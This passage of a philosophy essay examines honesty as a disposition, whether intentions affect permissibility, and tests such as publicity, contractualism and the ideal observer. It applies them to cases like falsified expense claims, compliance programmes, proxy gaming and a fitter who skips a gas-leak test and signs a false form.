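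But even a company that cares only about cash should be wary of the £5 figure, because it covers only the risk of a camera failure. A man who avoids stealing only because somebody would see him may also steal if he learns a colleague's password or gets a job with no cameras. Ten years of cash office records can't help the company estimate those risks, because they all come from the one situation in which Frank behaves well.

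Frank could say that without an opportunity to steal, he has no real disposition to steal. Pettit rejects this kind of argument, saying that a gold-digger is still disposed to sponge on a man who has lost his money.

One objection to Pettit is that Ellen's honesty gives the firm little security, since she could stop being honest next year. Pettit grants that dispositions can change, but he thinks what matters is how she deliberates while she is honest. An honest person doesn't work out whether theft would pay, because theft isn't among the options she considers. So a passing temptation is less likely to change what she does.

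Hurley raises a harder objection, using the example of friendship. If somebody conditioned a stranger to do me favours reliably in every situation, as in *A Clockwork Orange*, I might be glad of the favours, but I wouldn't have gained a friend. Similarly, if somebody conditioned Frank so thoroughly that he could never steal, the cash would be safe, but it would be odd to call him honest. If that is right, honesty requires acting well across many situations, but it also matters why the person would act well, as it does in the debate about moral worth.

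Hurley also points out that Pettit's argument gives me a reason to want other people to be honest, but less clearly a reason to be honest myself. Hume's sensible knave could accept everything Pettit says about the value of honest people and still cheat whenever nobody could tell.

### Does Frank wrong anyone?

Frank has taken nothing. Suppose he has also never thought about what he would do if the cameras failed, so he has no secret plan to steal. Some philosophers would say he therefore wrongs nobody.

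The philosopher George Sher takes an extreme version of this position. *The Sheriff in Our Minds* (2022), a reply to him, quotes his claim that "the realm of the purely mental is best regarded as a morality-free zone". Two of his reasons are that rules against thoughts, unlike rules against actions, have no clear boundaries, and that our thoughts are closed off from other people. The reply is that many rules about actions have unclear boundaries too, such as a rule that business dinners be "reasonable".

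A more moderate argument starts from what wronging is. According to *Moral Agency in Believing*, when one person wrongs another, the wrong must consist in something she does or brings about. It is then puzzling how a belief could wrong anyone, since we can't believe things at will. The paper nonetheless defends the idea that beliefs can wrong people, and the idea has some plausibility. If your partner assumes the worst about you, you may feel owed an apology for the belief itself. But the case for saying that Frank wrongs someone is weaker, because he has only a tendency, which he may not know about, and hasn't formed a belief about anyone.

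It helps to separate the disposition from the conduct around it. *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* makes a similar distinction for beliefs. It allows that your partner may have owed you a chance to explain before believing the worst, but denies that the belief itself wrongs you. Frank would wrong the firm if he knew what he was like and assured his manager at the interview that she could trust him with cash. He would probably also wrong it by testing which cameras had a loose cable. If he does neither and only has the tendency, it seems better to say that he is dishonest but has not wronged anyone.

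Pettit can accept that. On his account, Frank fails to give his colleagues the good of honesty, but failing to give people a good doesn't always wrong them.

Pettit's account of respect covers roughly the opposite case, in which someone has the power to interfere with others but no wish to use it. He discusses Torvald, the husband in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, who has legal power over what his wife Nora may read and whom she may see. Even if Torvald lets her do as she likes, she still depends on his permission. Pettit therefore thinks respect requires both a good disposition in Torvald and legal limits on his power. Nora has a complaint even if Torvald would never interfere, but it is mainly about the power the law gives him.

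### Can a bad intention make an act wrong?

Now suppose Frank does act on a bad motive. He finds out that a colleague has been making false expense claims and reports her because he wants her job. An honest employee might have sent the same report. If Frank's motive makes sending it wrong, then the same act can be permissible for one person and impermissible for another in the same position.

McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, says that until about forty years earlier, most moral philosophers thought the intention behind an act could affect whether it was permissible. They usually expressed this through the doctrine of double effect. Under this doctrine, it can be permissible to cause serious harm, even innocent deaths, as a side effect of pursuing a good end important enough to justify the harm, but not as an intended end or means. *Defending the Doctrine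 of Double Effect* reports that writers usually trace the idea to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence, and that even its critics admit it is intuitively appealing.

The standard example is a pair of bombers that the philosopher Michael Bratman describes in a passage reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*. Strategic Bomber attacks a munitions plant, knowing that the explosion will kill the children in a nearby school. Terror Bomber attacks the school so that the children's deaths will demoralise the enemy. Both missions kill the children and weaken the enemy to the same degree. Many people think only Strategic Bomber's attack could be permissible, and the doctrine of double effect explains this by what each bomber intends.

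Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon deny that intentions matter in this way. As Holton summarises the idea behind their criticism, someone deciding whether an action is permissible should look outward, to the action. Suppose a pilot asks whether he may bomb the plant. We would want to know how much the plant matters to the war and how many children are nearby. It would be strange to tell him to examine his feelings about the children first. If he turned out to hate them, it is hard to see what we would gain by sending another pilot to drop the same bomb.

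A critic of double effect can still condemn Terror Bomber, because the only military benefit of his attack comes from killing children, and that benefit does not justify the attack, whatever he has in mind. In *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon (2008) discusses a similar contrast between tactical bombing and terrorism, where the moral difference may seem to lie in what the attackers are aiming at. Grover explains in a review of the book that Scanlon separates an action's permissibility from its meaning. On Scanlon's view, the agent's reasons rarely affect permissibility, but they do affect meaning, which is what matters for blame.

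Defenders of double effect have several replies. FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, agrees that it would be absurd for permissibility to depend on a particular agent's character, but says that the doctrine, properly stated, doesn't imply this. He distinguishes types of act from particular instances. On one version of this idea, a pilot who hates the children may still bomb the plant if someone could justify bombing it without aiming at their deaths. Holton suggests looking at the doctrine in light of moral resolutions, which people make in calm moments because they may judge badly during a war or after a terrorist attack. A pilot who considers only his circumstances, and not his own intentions, may convince himself that the school is a good target.

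The critics seem to be right about most ordinary conduct, but there are exceptions. Intention partly defines some acts, such as lying. An employee who types £84 instead of £48 has lied if she did it on purpose, but not if she did it by mistake. If she did lie, her further motive, such as greed or an unpaid rent bill, doesn't change that. Discrimination is another likely exception. If two candidates are equally good, a manager may choose either, but many people think she acts wrongly if she rejects one because of his race.

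Neither exception applies to Kant's shopkeeper, who lies to nobody and treats his customers alike. Double effect doesn't condemn him either, because he intends no harm. So both sides of the dispute can agree that he may charge fair prices for the sake of his profits, and that an employee may file honest claims for the sake of her record.

Frank's report about his colleague is a little harder to judge, since he does want her to lose her job. But if the claims are false and he describes them accurately, the firm has good reason to look into them, and it would be odd to tell Frank to keep quiet until he had better motives. We can think less of him and still be glad he reported them.

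However, the firm should consider Frank's motive when it decides how far to rely on him. The motive gives him a reason to exaggerate, so somebody else should check the claims he reported. If those claims are false, his report was accurate, but that is weak evidence that he would have told the truth about an innocent colleague whose job he also wanted.

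## How should we judge whether an action is acceptable?

An accountant about to bill a client for a review she never did might ask herself whether anyone would find out. The answer depends on how carefully the client reads his invoices, whether her assistant talks and how well she lies. If the client hires a sharper bookkeeper next month, the answer will change, but the bill will be just as false.

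To decide whether she may send the bill, she needs to ask about the bill and the people it affects. Philosophers have suggested asking whether she could send it openly, whether the people affected would agree to it if they knew the facts, or whether an informed and impartial judge would approve.

### Could I do this openly?

In an appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant argued that a political action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the agent could not make public the maxim, or principle, behind it. One of his examples is a state that promises to help an ally but means to break the promise if its own survival is at stake. If the state announced this policy, nobody would want the alliance.

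The accountant's maxim is something like "I charge for checks I haven't made when the client won't notice". If she told her clients this, she would soon lose them all. Asking what would happen if she told them is a better test than asking whether she would be caught, because she has to imagine that the client already knows.

Some good actions fail the publicity test. Suppose a family in an occupied country hides a refugee from police who would kill him. The family is right to hide him, but announcing it would defeat their purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of police who plan to raid the local mafia. They have to keep the date secret for the raid to work, but that doesn't make the raid unjust.

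The police can pass the test by describing their plan more generally. They can announce that they raid criminals without warning, while keeping the date secret. Similarly, a firm can tell its staff that it audits claims at random without telling them which ones.

If the test is whether the principle behind an action could be announced publicly, rewording the principle can make almost any action pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of courts that aim at peace but keep it best if people think they aim at justice. The courts could not announce that they mislead people about their aim, but they might safely announce a vaguer principle, that officials may let people mistake one legitimate goal for another if this serves the real one. Kant doesn't explain how general the principle should be.

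The philosopher David Luban suggested revising the test so that defeat by publicity counts against a plan only if the plan would be defeated at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. The accountant's clients would be justified in leaving her, but the police would not be justified in killing the refugee. The revised test gives the right verdict in both cases, but only to someone who can already tell which opposition is justified.

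In *Making the Ideal Real*, Zinkin (2016) extends Kant's idea to personal morality and finds in Kant's work a duty not to keep our maxims secret. Christine Korsgaard had argued that we may sometimes sidestep the moral law when we face evil, and Zinkin replies that we should respond to it with publicity. Publicity may well help to bring down a murderous regime, but it is hard to see how it helps a family when the police are at their door.

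Kant recognised that passing the test proves little, because someone with decidedly superior power has no need to hide his plans. For example, the only employer in a remote town can tell his workers that he will pay them half of what he promised and still do it, because they can't stop him and have nowhere else to go.

### Can secrecy make an act right?

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued that it may be right to do something secretly that it would be wrong to do openly, and that it is best to keep this opinion fairly secret too. He admitted that ordinary people firmly reject the idea. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine* reproduces the passage.

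His reason was that exceptions spread. He compared lying with celibacy, because either would be disastrous if everyone practiced it. We can openly allow celibacy because most people will want to marry anyway. But if we openly allowed people to lie whenever it seemed useful, their reluctance to lie would fade. So a utilitarian who tells a useful lie may have good reason to keep condemning lies in public.

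An examiner might reason this way when she passes a student who is one mark short and whose father has just died. If she announced her decision, other students would ask for marks too, and some would invent bereavements.

Bernard Williams called this sort of view "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. He objected to an elite that lives by one morality and teaches everyone else another. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010), in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, defend Sidgwick, arguing that his conclusion seems to follow if only consequences matter. Brad Hooker's reply, *Publicity in morality*, grants that it follows from the standard form of consequentialism, and notes that de Lazari-Radek and Singer also see strong reasons for openness in most circumstances. Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, argues that the usual arguments for requiring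 a moral theory to be public fail.

Even if Sidgwick is right, his argument doesn't help the accountant. In the examiner's case, secrecy prevents a harm because it stops other students from copying the excuse. The accountant's client pays for a check he didn't get, whether or not other accountants do the same, and secrecy only keeps him from objecting.

People who make secret exceptions also judge their own cases. The examiner could reduce this danger by telling one sensible colleague what she plans to do, and if she is reluctant to, she should ask herself why.

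### Would the people affected agree?

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon defends a contractualist test that doesn't depend on secrecy, under which an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. To apply the test, we compare what people would have to put up with if everyone were free to act this way with what they would have to put up with if nobody were.

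If accountants were allowed to bill for checks they never made, clients would lose money and might rely on false accounts. Forbidding it would cost accountants fees they hadn't earned, so clients can reasonably reject a principle that allows it. In the refugee's case, the police would object to a principle that allows people to hide him, but their objection isn't reasonable because they would lose only the chance to commit a murder.

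People's actual agreement can be misleading, so the test shouldn't be shortened to "Would they agree?" The workers in the remote town may sign a contract for half pay because they have children to feed. An embezzler won't agree to let a colleague report him, even though he has no good objection. And a patient with severe dementia can't answer the question.

Critics suspect that asking what people could *reasonably* reject is circular. Perhaps we find the client's objection reasonable only because we already think the bill is wrong. Scanlon answers that people object to burdens like losing money, running a risk or being treated worse than others, and that we can recognise these before we decide what is wrong. This seems right about the bill.

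It is less clear how the test accounts for the number of people affected. Scanlon imagines a technician at a television station who is trapped by fallen equipment and getting painful electric shocks. The station can't free him without interrupting a World Cup match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks it should free him at once, because no single viewer has nearly as strong a complaint. Most people would agree. But if we only compare individuals' complaints, it is hard to explain why a rescuer should save five strangers instead of one, since each stands to lose the same. Scanlon thinks the extra people can break the tie, but critics doubt that he can allow this without adding up complaints after all.

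### Would an impartial judge approve?

In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth described the most demanding judge. On his account, to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine how everyone involved feels. She is consistent, has no personal interests or passions that favour anyone, and is otherwise a normal human being.

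Firth's observer knows about the missing check, so the accountant gains nothing by hiding it. Adeimantus worried that wrongdoers could bribe all-seeing gods with sacrifices, but this observer does not want sacrifices. She would presumably approve of the family who hid the refugee and condemn the employer, however frank he is.

One objection is that two ideal observers might disagree. Richard Brandt pointed out that people's reactions depend partly on how they grew up, and learning more facts may not remove the resulting differences. Another objection goes back to Plato. If the observer approves of an act because it is right, her approval doesn't explain what makes it right. But if the act is right only because she approves, it is unclear why we should care about her approval.

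Nobody can consult the judge, so the accountant has to imagine her, and will probably imagine someone who shares her own opinions. The accountant feels her own need for the money much more strongly than her client's loss. It would be safer to describe the case to a friend without saying whether she is the accountant or the client.

Someone can apply any of these tests without thinking about why it usually works. Used that way, it becomes one more proxy.

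| Question, applied mechanically | Hiding the refugee | Openly paying half of what was promised |
|---|---|---|
| Would I be caught? | Wrong, if the neighbours talk | Acceptable, because nobody can punish it |
| Could I do this openly? | Wrong | Acceptable |
| Would everyone affected agree? | Wrong, because the police object | Acceptable, if the workers sign |
| Would the judge I imagine approve? | Depends on who is imagining | Depends on who is imagining |

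A person who wants to keep something secret can learn more from the tests by combining them. She can ask who would stop her if they knew, and whether they would be justified. The police would stop the family but would not be justified in doing so, whereas the accountant's client would be justified in stopping her.

### Evidence that is hard to fake

When we judge someone else, we also have to find out what they did, and they may not want us to. A clean record is easier to fake than some other kinds of evidence.

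Suppose a builder skips a safety check on one working day in five, and an inspector visits his site 12 times a year. If she always comes on the first Monday of the month, he can pass every time by being careful on those Mondays. If she comes on random days without warning, his chance of passing all 12 visits is 0.8^12, or about 7 per cent. The council pays for the same number of visits either way. (She should also look at work he has already finished, because he can put on a harness when he sees her at the gate but can't redo last week's wiring.)

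An investigator can also review how someone made a decision. A hospital that wants to know whether a surgeon was right to operate can ask what she knew, which alternatives she considered and what she told the patient. In the bypass experiments, knowing the outcome affected how people rated such decisions, so it would help to remove the outcome from the file. Notes from the time are better evidence than memories, but surgeons who expect a review will write their notes with the reviewer in mind. A surgeon can tick a box marked "risks discussed" without discussing them, so the reviewer could ask the patient what she remembers hearing.

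Several measures are better than one if they have different weaknesses. Suppose two checks on expense claims each miss 30 per cent of false ones. If their mistakes are independent, only 9 per cent of false claims will get past both. If both rely on the same receipt, a good forgery may fool both, and up to 30 per cent of false claims could still get through. Adding checks also means flagging more honest claims. Two independent checks that each wrongly flag 5 per cent of honest claims will together flag nearly 10 per cent, so a flag should lead to a closer look before anyone makes an accusation.

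### Does the programme work in practice?

American prosecutors face this problem when they decide how to treat a company whose staff have broken the law. Most large companies have a compliance programme, a set of rules, training and reporting lines meant to prevent and detect crimes. A company can easily produce a thick manual and a chart showing that every employee has finished the training.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) therefore gives prosecutors three questions to ask:

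1. Is the programme well designed?
2. Does the company apply it earnestly and in good faith, with enough resources and power to make it effective?
3. Does it work in practice?

According to Utah State University's *US DOJ Evaluation "Hallmarks Summary"*, a well-designed compliance programme should detect the misconduct most likely in the company's line of business. A builder whose managers bribe planning officials shouldn't get much credit for an excellent course on insider trading. BP made a similar mistake when it took falling injury rates as evidence that its refineries were safe from explosions.

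A company can't show that its compliance programme works by citing how few calls its hotline gets, because staff may have nothing to report or may be afraid to report misconduct. It would learn more by making a few test complaints and tracking how they are handled. A single crime doesn't show that the programme failed, just as one death doesn't show that a surgeon was careless.

In December 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice issued further guidance for companies that develop, deploy or use advanced AI, which it calls "super intelligence". In the announcement, *Department of Justice Super Intelligence Task Force Issues Guidance for Corporate Compliance* (2026), a co-chair of the task force urged companies to limit what AI agents have authority to do, monitor their effects in real time and welcome independent testing. These are all ways to find out what a system does, which a written policy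 can't show.

### Owning up before anyone asks

People also give evidence about themselves when they admit to something nobody has discovered. The Department of Justice rewards companies for doing this. Mondaq's *2026 Mid-Year Update On DOJ Corporate And White Collar Enforcement* (2026) describes a March 2026 policy under which prosecutors will not charge a company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and remedies the misconduct, unless there are aggravating circumstances. To get the best terms, the company has to reach the department before a whistleblower does. It must also hand over its illegal profits and compensate victims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Issues Corporate Enforcement Directive* (2026).

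Rewarding companies for confessing makes a confession weaker evidence of honesty. Suppose a company has made $20 million from a fraud. If it confesses, it gives back the $20 million. If it keeps quiet and gets caught, it will pay $100 million in all. A company that cares only about money will confess if it puts the chance of getting caught above 20 per cent, since 0.2 × $100 million = $20 million. When a company confesses to something that nobody was likely to find, we have more reason to think it is honest.

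A company's motive for confessing matters less to prosecutors who mainly want to learn about frauds. An October 2026 directive requires the Justice Department's fraud division to design incentives for whistleblowers, including some who took part in the crime. If the incentives work, more companies will expect to be caught and will confess. Kelley Drye's *DOJ Identifies New Corporate Fraud Charging Factors* (2026) explains that the directive also requires prosecutors to give great weight to whether a company hid its conduct from the government or its auditors. This makes concealment riskier for companies that can't be sure it will succeed.

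### Repairing a proxy that fails

Once people know which evidence counts, they will try to produce it, so even good evidence may become less reliable. Neth considers several remedies for proxies that fail and finds each incomplete.

One approach is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed this can work in their model if the person in charge always measures both the feature where added resources increase true value most and the feature where they increase it least. Resources then move from the second feature to the first. In Neth's example, when speed is 4 and care is 2, a little more care adds four times as much value as a little more speed for the same resources.

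As Neth points out, the method assumes that an employer can measure every feature when its turn comes, and how much each contributes to true value. An employer who knew all this would hardly need a proxy. The employer must also hold all the other features steady, including any that can't be measured. The proof also relies on the technical condition that there is no lower limit on how bad things can get.

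An employer could instead require staff to do well on several proxies, which is harder to do while neglecting one kind of work. But adding more proxies won't protect an important part of the job if none of them measures it. A hospital can track infections, waiting times and complaints without learning whether doctors properly explain the risks of an operation.

The remedy that asks least of the employer is to push on the proxy until things get worse, then stop and look for a better one. He doesn't need to know how good things are, only whether they are improving. Neth thinks this is plausible for public policy but lists several problems:

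- True value may start to fall immediately, so stopping doesn't guarantee that the employer ends up better off than he began.
- If value depends on things nobody can measure, he may not be able to tell whether it is falling.
- The damage may appear long after he caused it.
- Something else may be to blame, such as a natural disaster, and the proxy may even have been helping.
- The institution may have legal or other reasons to carry on with a failing measure.

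Careful testing can reduce some of these problems. If a firm introduces a bonus in half its offices, chosen at random, and fully audits a sample of claims from both halves, it can separate the effect of the bonus from the effect of a bad year. The Haifa researchers used their four centres without a fine for the same kind of comparison. Delay is harder to deal with, because a three-month trial is long enough to find leaking windscreens but not accounting errors that surface after five years. For work of that kind, the firm should keep the bonus small.

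### When openness does damage

These remedies all require people to show more of what they do. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022) that demands for openness can damage experts' judgement, because they often have reasons that outsiders can't understand.

Suppose an experienced nurse wants to move a patient to intensive care because he looks wrong to her, though his test results are normal. She has to justify each transfer to a board of people who have never nursed. She can wait for the results to change so that she has a reason the board will accept, but then she isn't using all of her skill. Or she can move him now and mislead the board with an invented reason. Nguyen thinks we have to accept a trade-off rather than abolish transparency, because transparency also protects us from corrupt and biased experts.

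Defenders of accountability can reply that a nurse's hunch looks like favouritism from the outside. She may think a patient seems unwell only because he reminds her of her father. People have a claim to know how the experts and officials their lives depend on use their power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that freedom of information laws let citizens question the details of what civil servants do at any time, instead of waiting for an election. But it also mentions that officials who know they may be watched can discuss awkward matters aloud instead of in writing, which supports Nguyen.

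It also matters whom a person has to answer to. John Stuart Mill thought people should vote openly because voting honestly is a duty they owe to the public. But he admitted that an open voter would sometimes answer to a powerful person instead, and that a secret ballot might then be the lesser evil. A nurse who has to explain her decisions to a manager with a budget to protect is in a similar position.

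Instead of either believing the nurse or making her explain herself to amateurs, the hospital could have other experienced nurses review her decisions. It could also record her hunches and check whether the patients who worried her became seriously ill more often than similar patients who didn't. That would test her judgement without making her put it into words. Comparing outcomes won't work where the results never become clear, as with a curator's taste in paintings, and there the conflict Nguyen describes is much harder to avoid.

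### Doubt and guilt

A clean record leaves some doubt about whether someone is honest, but that doubt doesn't prove he is guilty. In a criminal trial, the court must treat the defendant as innocent until the state proves its case.

The presumption of innocence is a rule about how to treat a defendant. If it were a rule about belief, prosecutors could never bring a charge, because they would have to believe the defendant was innocent, and police officers could never suspect anyone enough to make an arrest. They may all think he is probably guilty, as long as nobody punishes him before the court has heard the evidence and found it strong enough.

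The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we take this literally, so that a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, a court should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. In the earlier example, an employee with ten clean years still had an 8 per cent chance of being a padder, but his firm can consistently believe that figure and treat him as innocent.

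The firm needs less evidence for milder steps. A random audit takes an honest employee a few minutes, so the firm can check his claims even if it doesn't suspect him. It can also require two signatures for large payments, or decline to make him finance director. But if every employer refused to hire him because of a rumour, that would amount to punishment, so someone should investigate the rumour first.

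A high probability of guilt doesn't always justify punishment. Suppose a firm discovers that 95 per cent of a department's staff pad their expense claims, and dismisses one member without looking at hers. She is probably guilty, but the firm would have dismissed her even if she had been honest. If firms punished people on that basis, staff in bad departments would have nothing to gain by staying honest. The firm should first check her claims, which are evidence of her own conduct.

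### The skipped inspection

A contractor fits new gas pipes in a block of flats. The rules and his contract require him to test them for leaks before he closes up the walls. The test takes an hour, it is late on a Friday and the joints look good to him, so he skips it and signs the form saying he did it. Ten years later, nothing has leaked and nobody has checked.

We can first estimate the risk as he could have judged it that Friday. Suppose that one job in 500 has a leak that only the test would find, and one such leak in 20 causes an explosion that kills two people on average. Skipping the test then carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an explosion, or 0.0002 expected deaths. If we value preventing a death at £2 million, the test is worth £400, so he should have spent the hour on it, at a cost of about £60.

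He might say that he is ten times as careful as most fitters, which would reduce the value of the test to £40. He may be, but people who skip tests have little evidence of how good their joints are, and he would be exposing tenants to a risk they knew nothing about. He had also agreed to do the test, and the client had paid for it. If he thought it was a waste of an hour, he could have told the client and offered a lower price without it.

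The fitter's choice fails all three tests, though the observer test needs care. He could not have announced that he skips leak tests when he is in a hurry, because tenants would rightly have insisted on a test. Each of them could reasonably reject a principle that lets fitters risk tenants' lives to get home an hour earlier. But an observer who knows every fact would know that the joints were sound, so she might see no harm in skipping the test, just as she could safely pick the right drug in Jackson's example. We therefore have to ask whether she would approve of how he chose, given what he knew.

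So he acted wrongly when he skipped the test, and ten uneventful years don't change that. He also lied on the form, which would have been wrong even if the test had been pointless. Anyone who later works on those pipes may rely on the form.

Different facts would change the verdict. If he had left because a colleague was badly hurt, he would have been right to go, but he should then have returned to do the test or told the client that he hadn't done it. If his supervisor had shown him a convincing forged record of a test, he would have had a good excuse.

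How much we should blame him depends partly on why he did it. If his employer paid him per flat and ignored complaints about the schedule, the employer shares the blame. He is just as reckless as a fitter who did the same thing and whose pipes exploded, although that fitter owes the victims far more. We can't tell whether he is habitually careless from one bad Friday, or from his clean record, since nobody has checked his work.

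Suppose the client comes to suspect him, perhaps because the form gives a time when the building was locked. She should have the pipes tested at once, since that protects the tenants and accuses nobody. If they pass, she will know the pipes are sound but not whether he tested them. She should also ask him for his account, see whether his gauge kept a record, and have someone check a random sample of his other jobs. Until she has good evidence, she shouldn't punish him, but she needn't let him work unsupervised on another block of flats.

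If the evidence confirms her suspicion, she can hold him responsible for skipping the test and falsifying the form, but not for an explosion, since none happened. From then on she could ask fitters for a photograph of the gauge. Because a fitter could reuse a photograph, she could also check some jobs herself without warning.

The contractor doesn't need to wait for any of this. He knows he never did the test, and the tenants are still living with untested pipes. He should tell the client and offer to pay for the test now.
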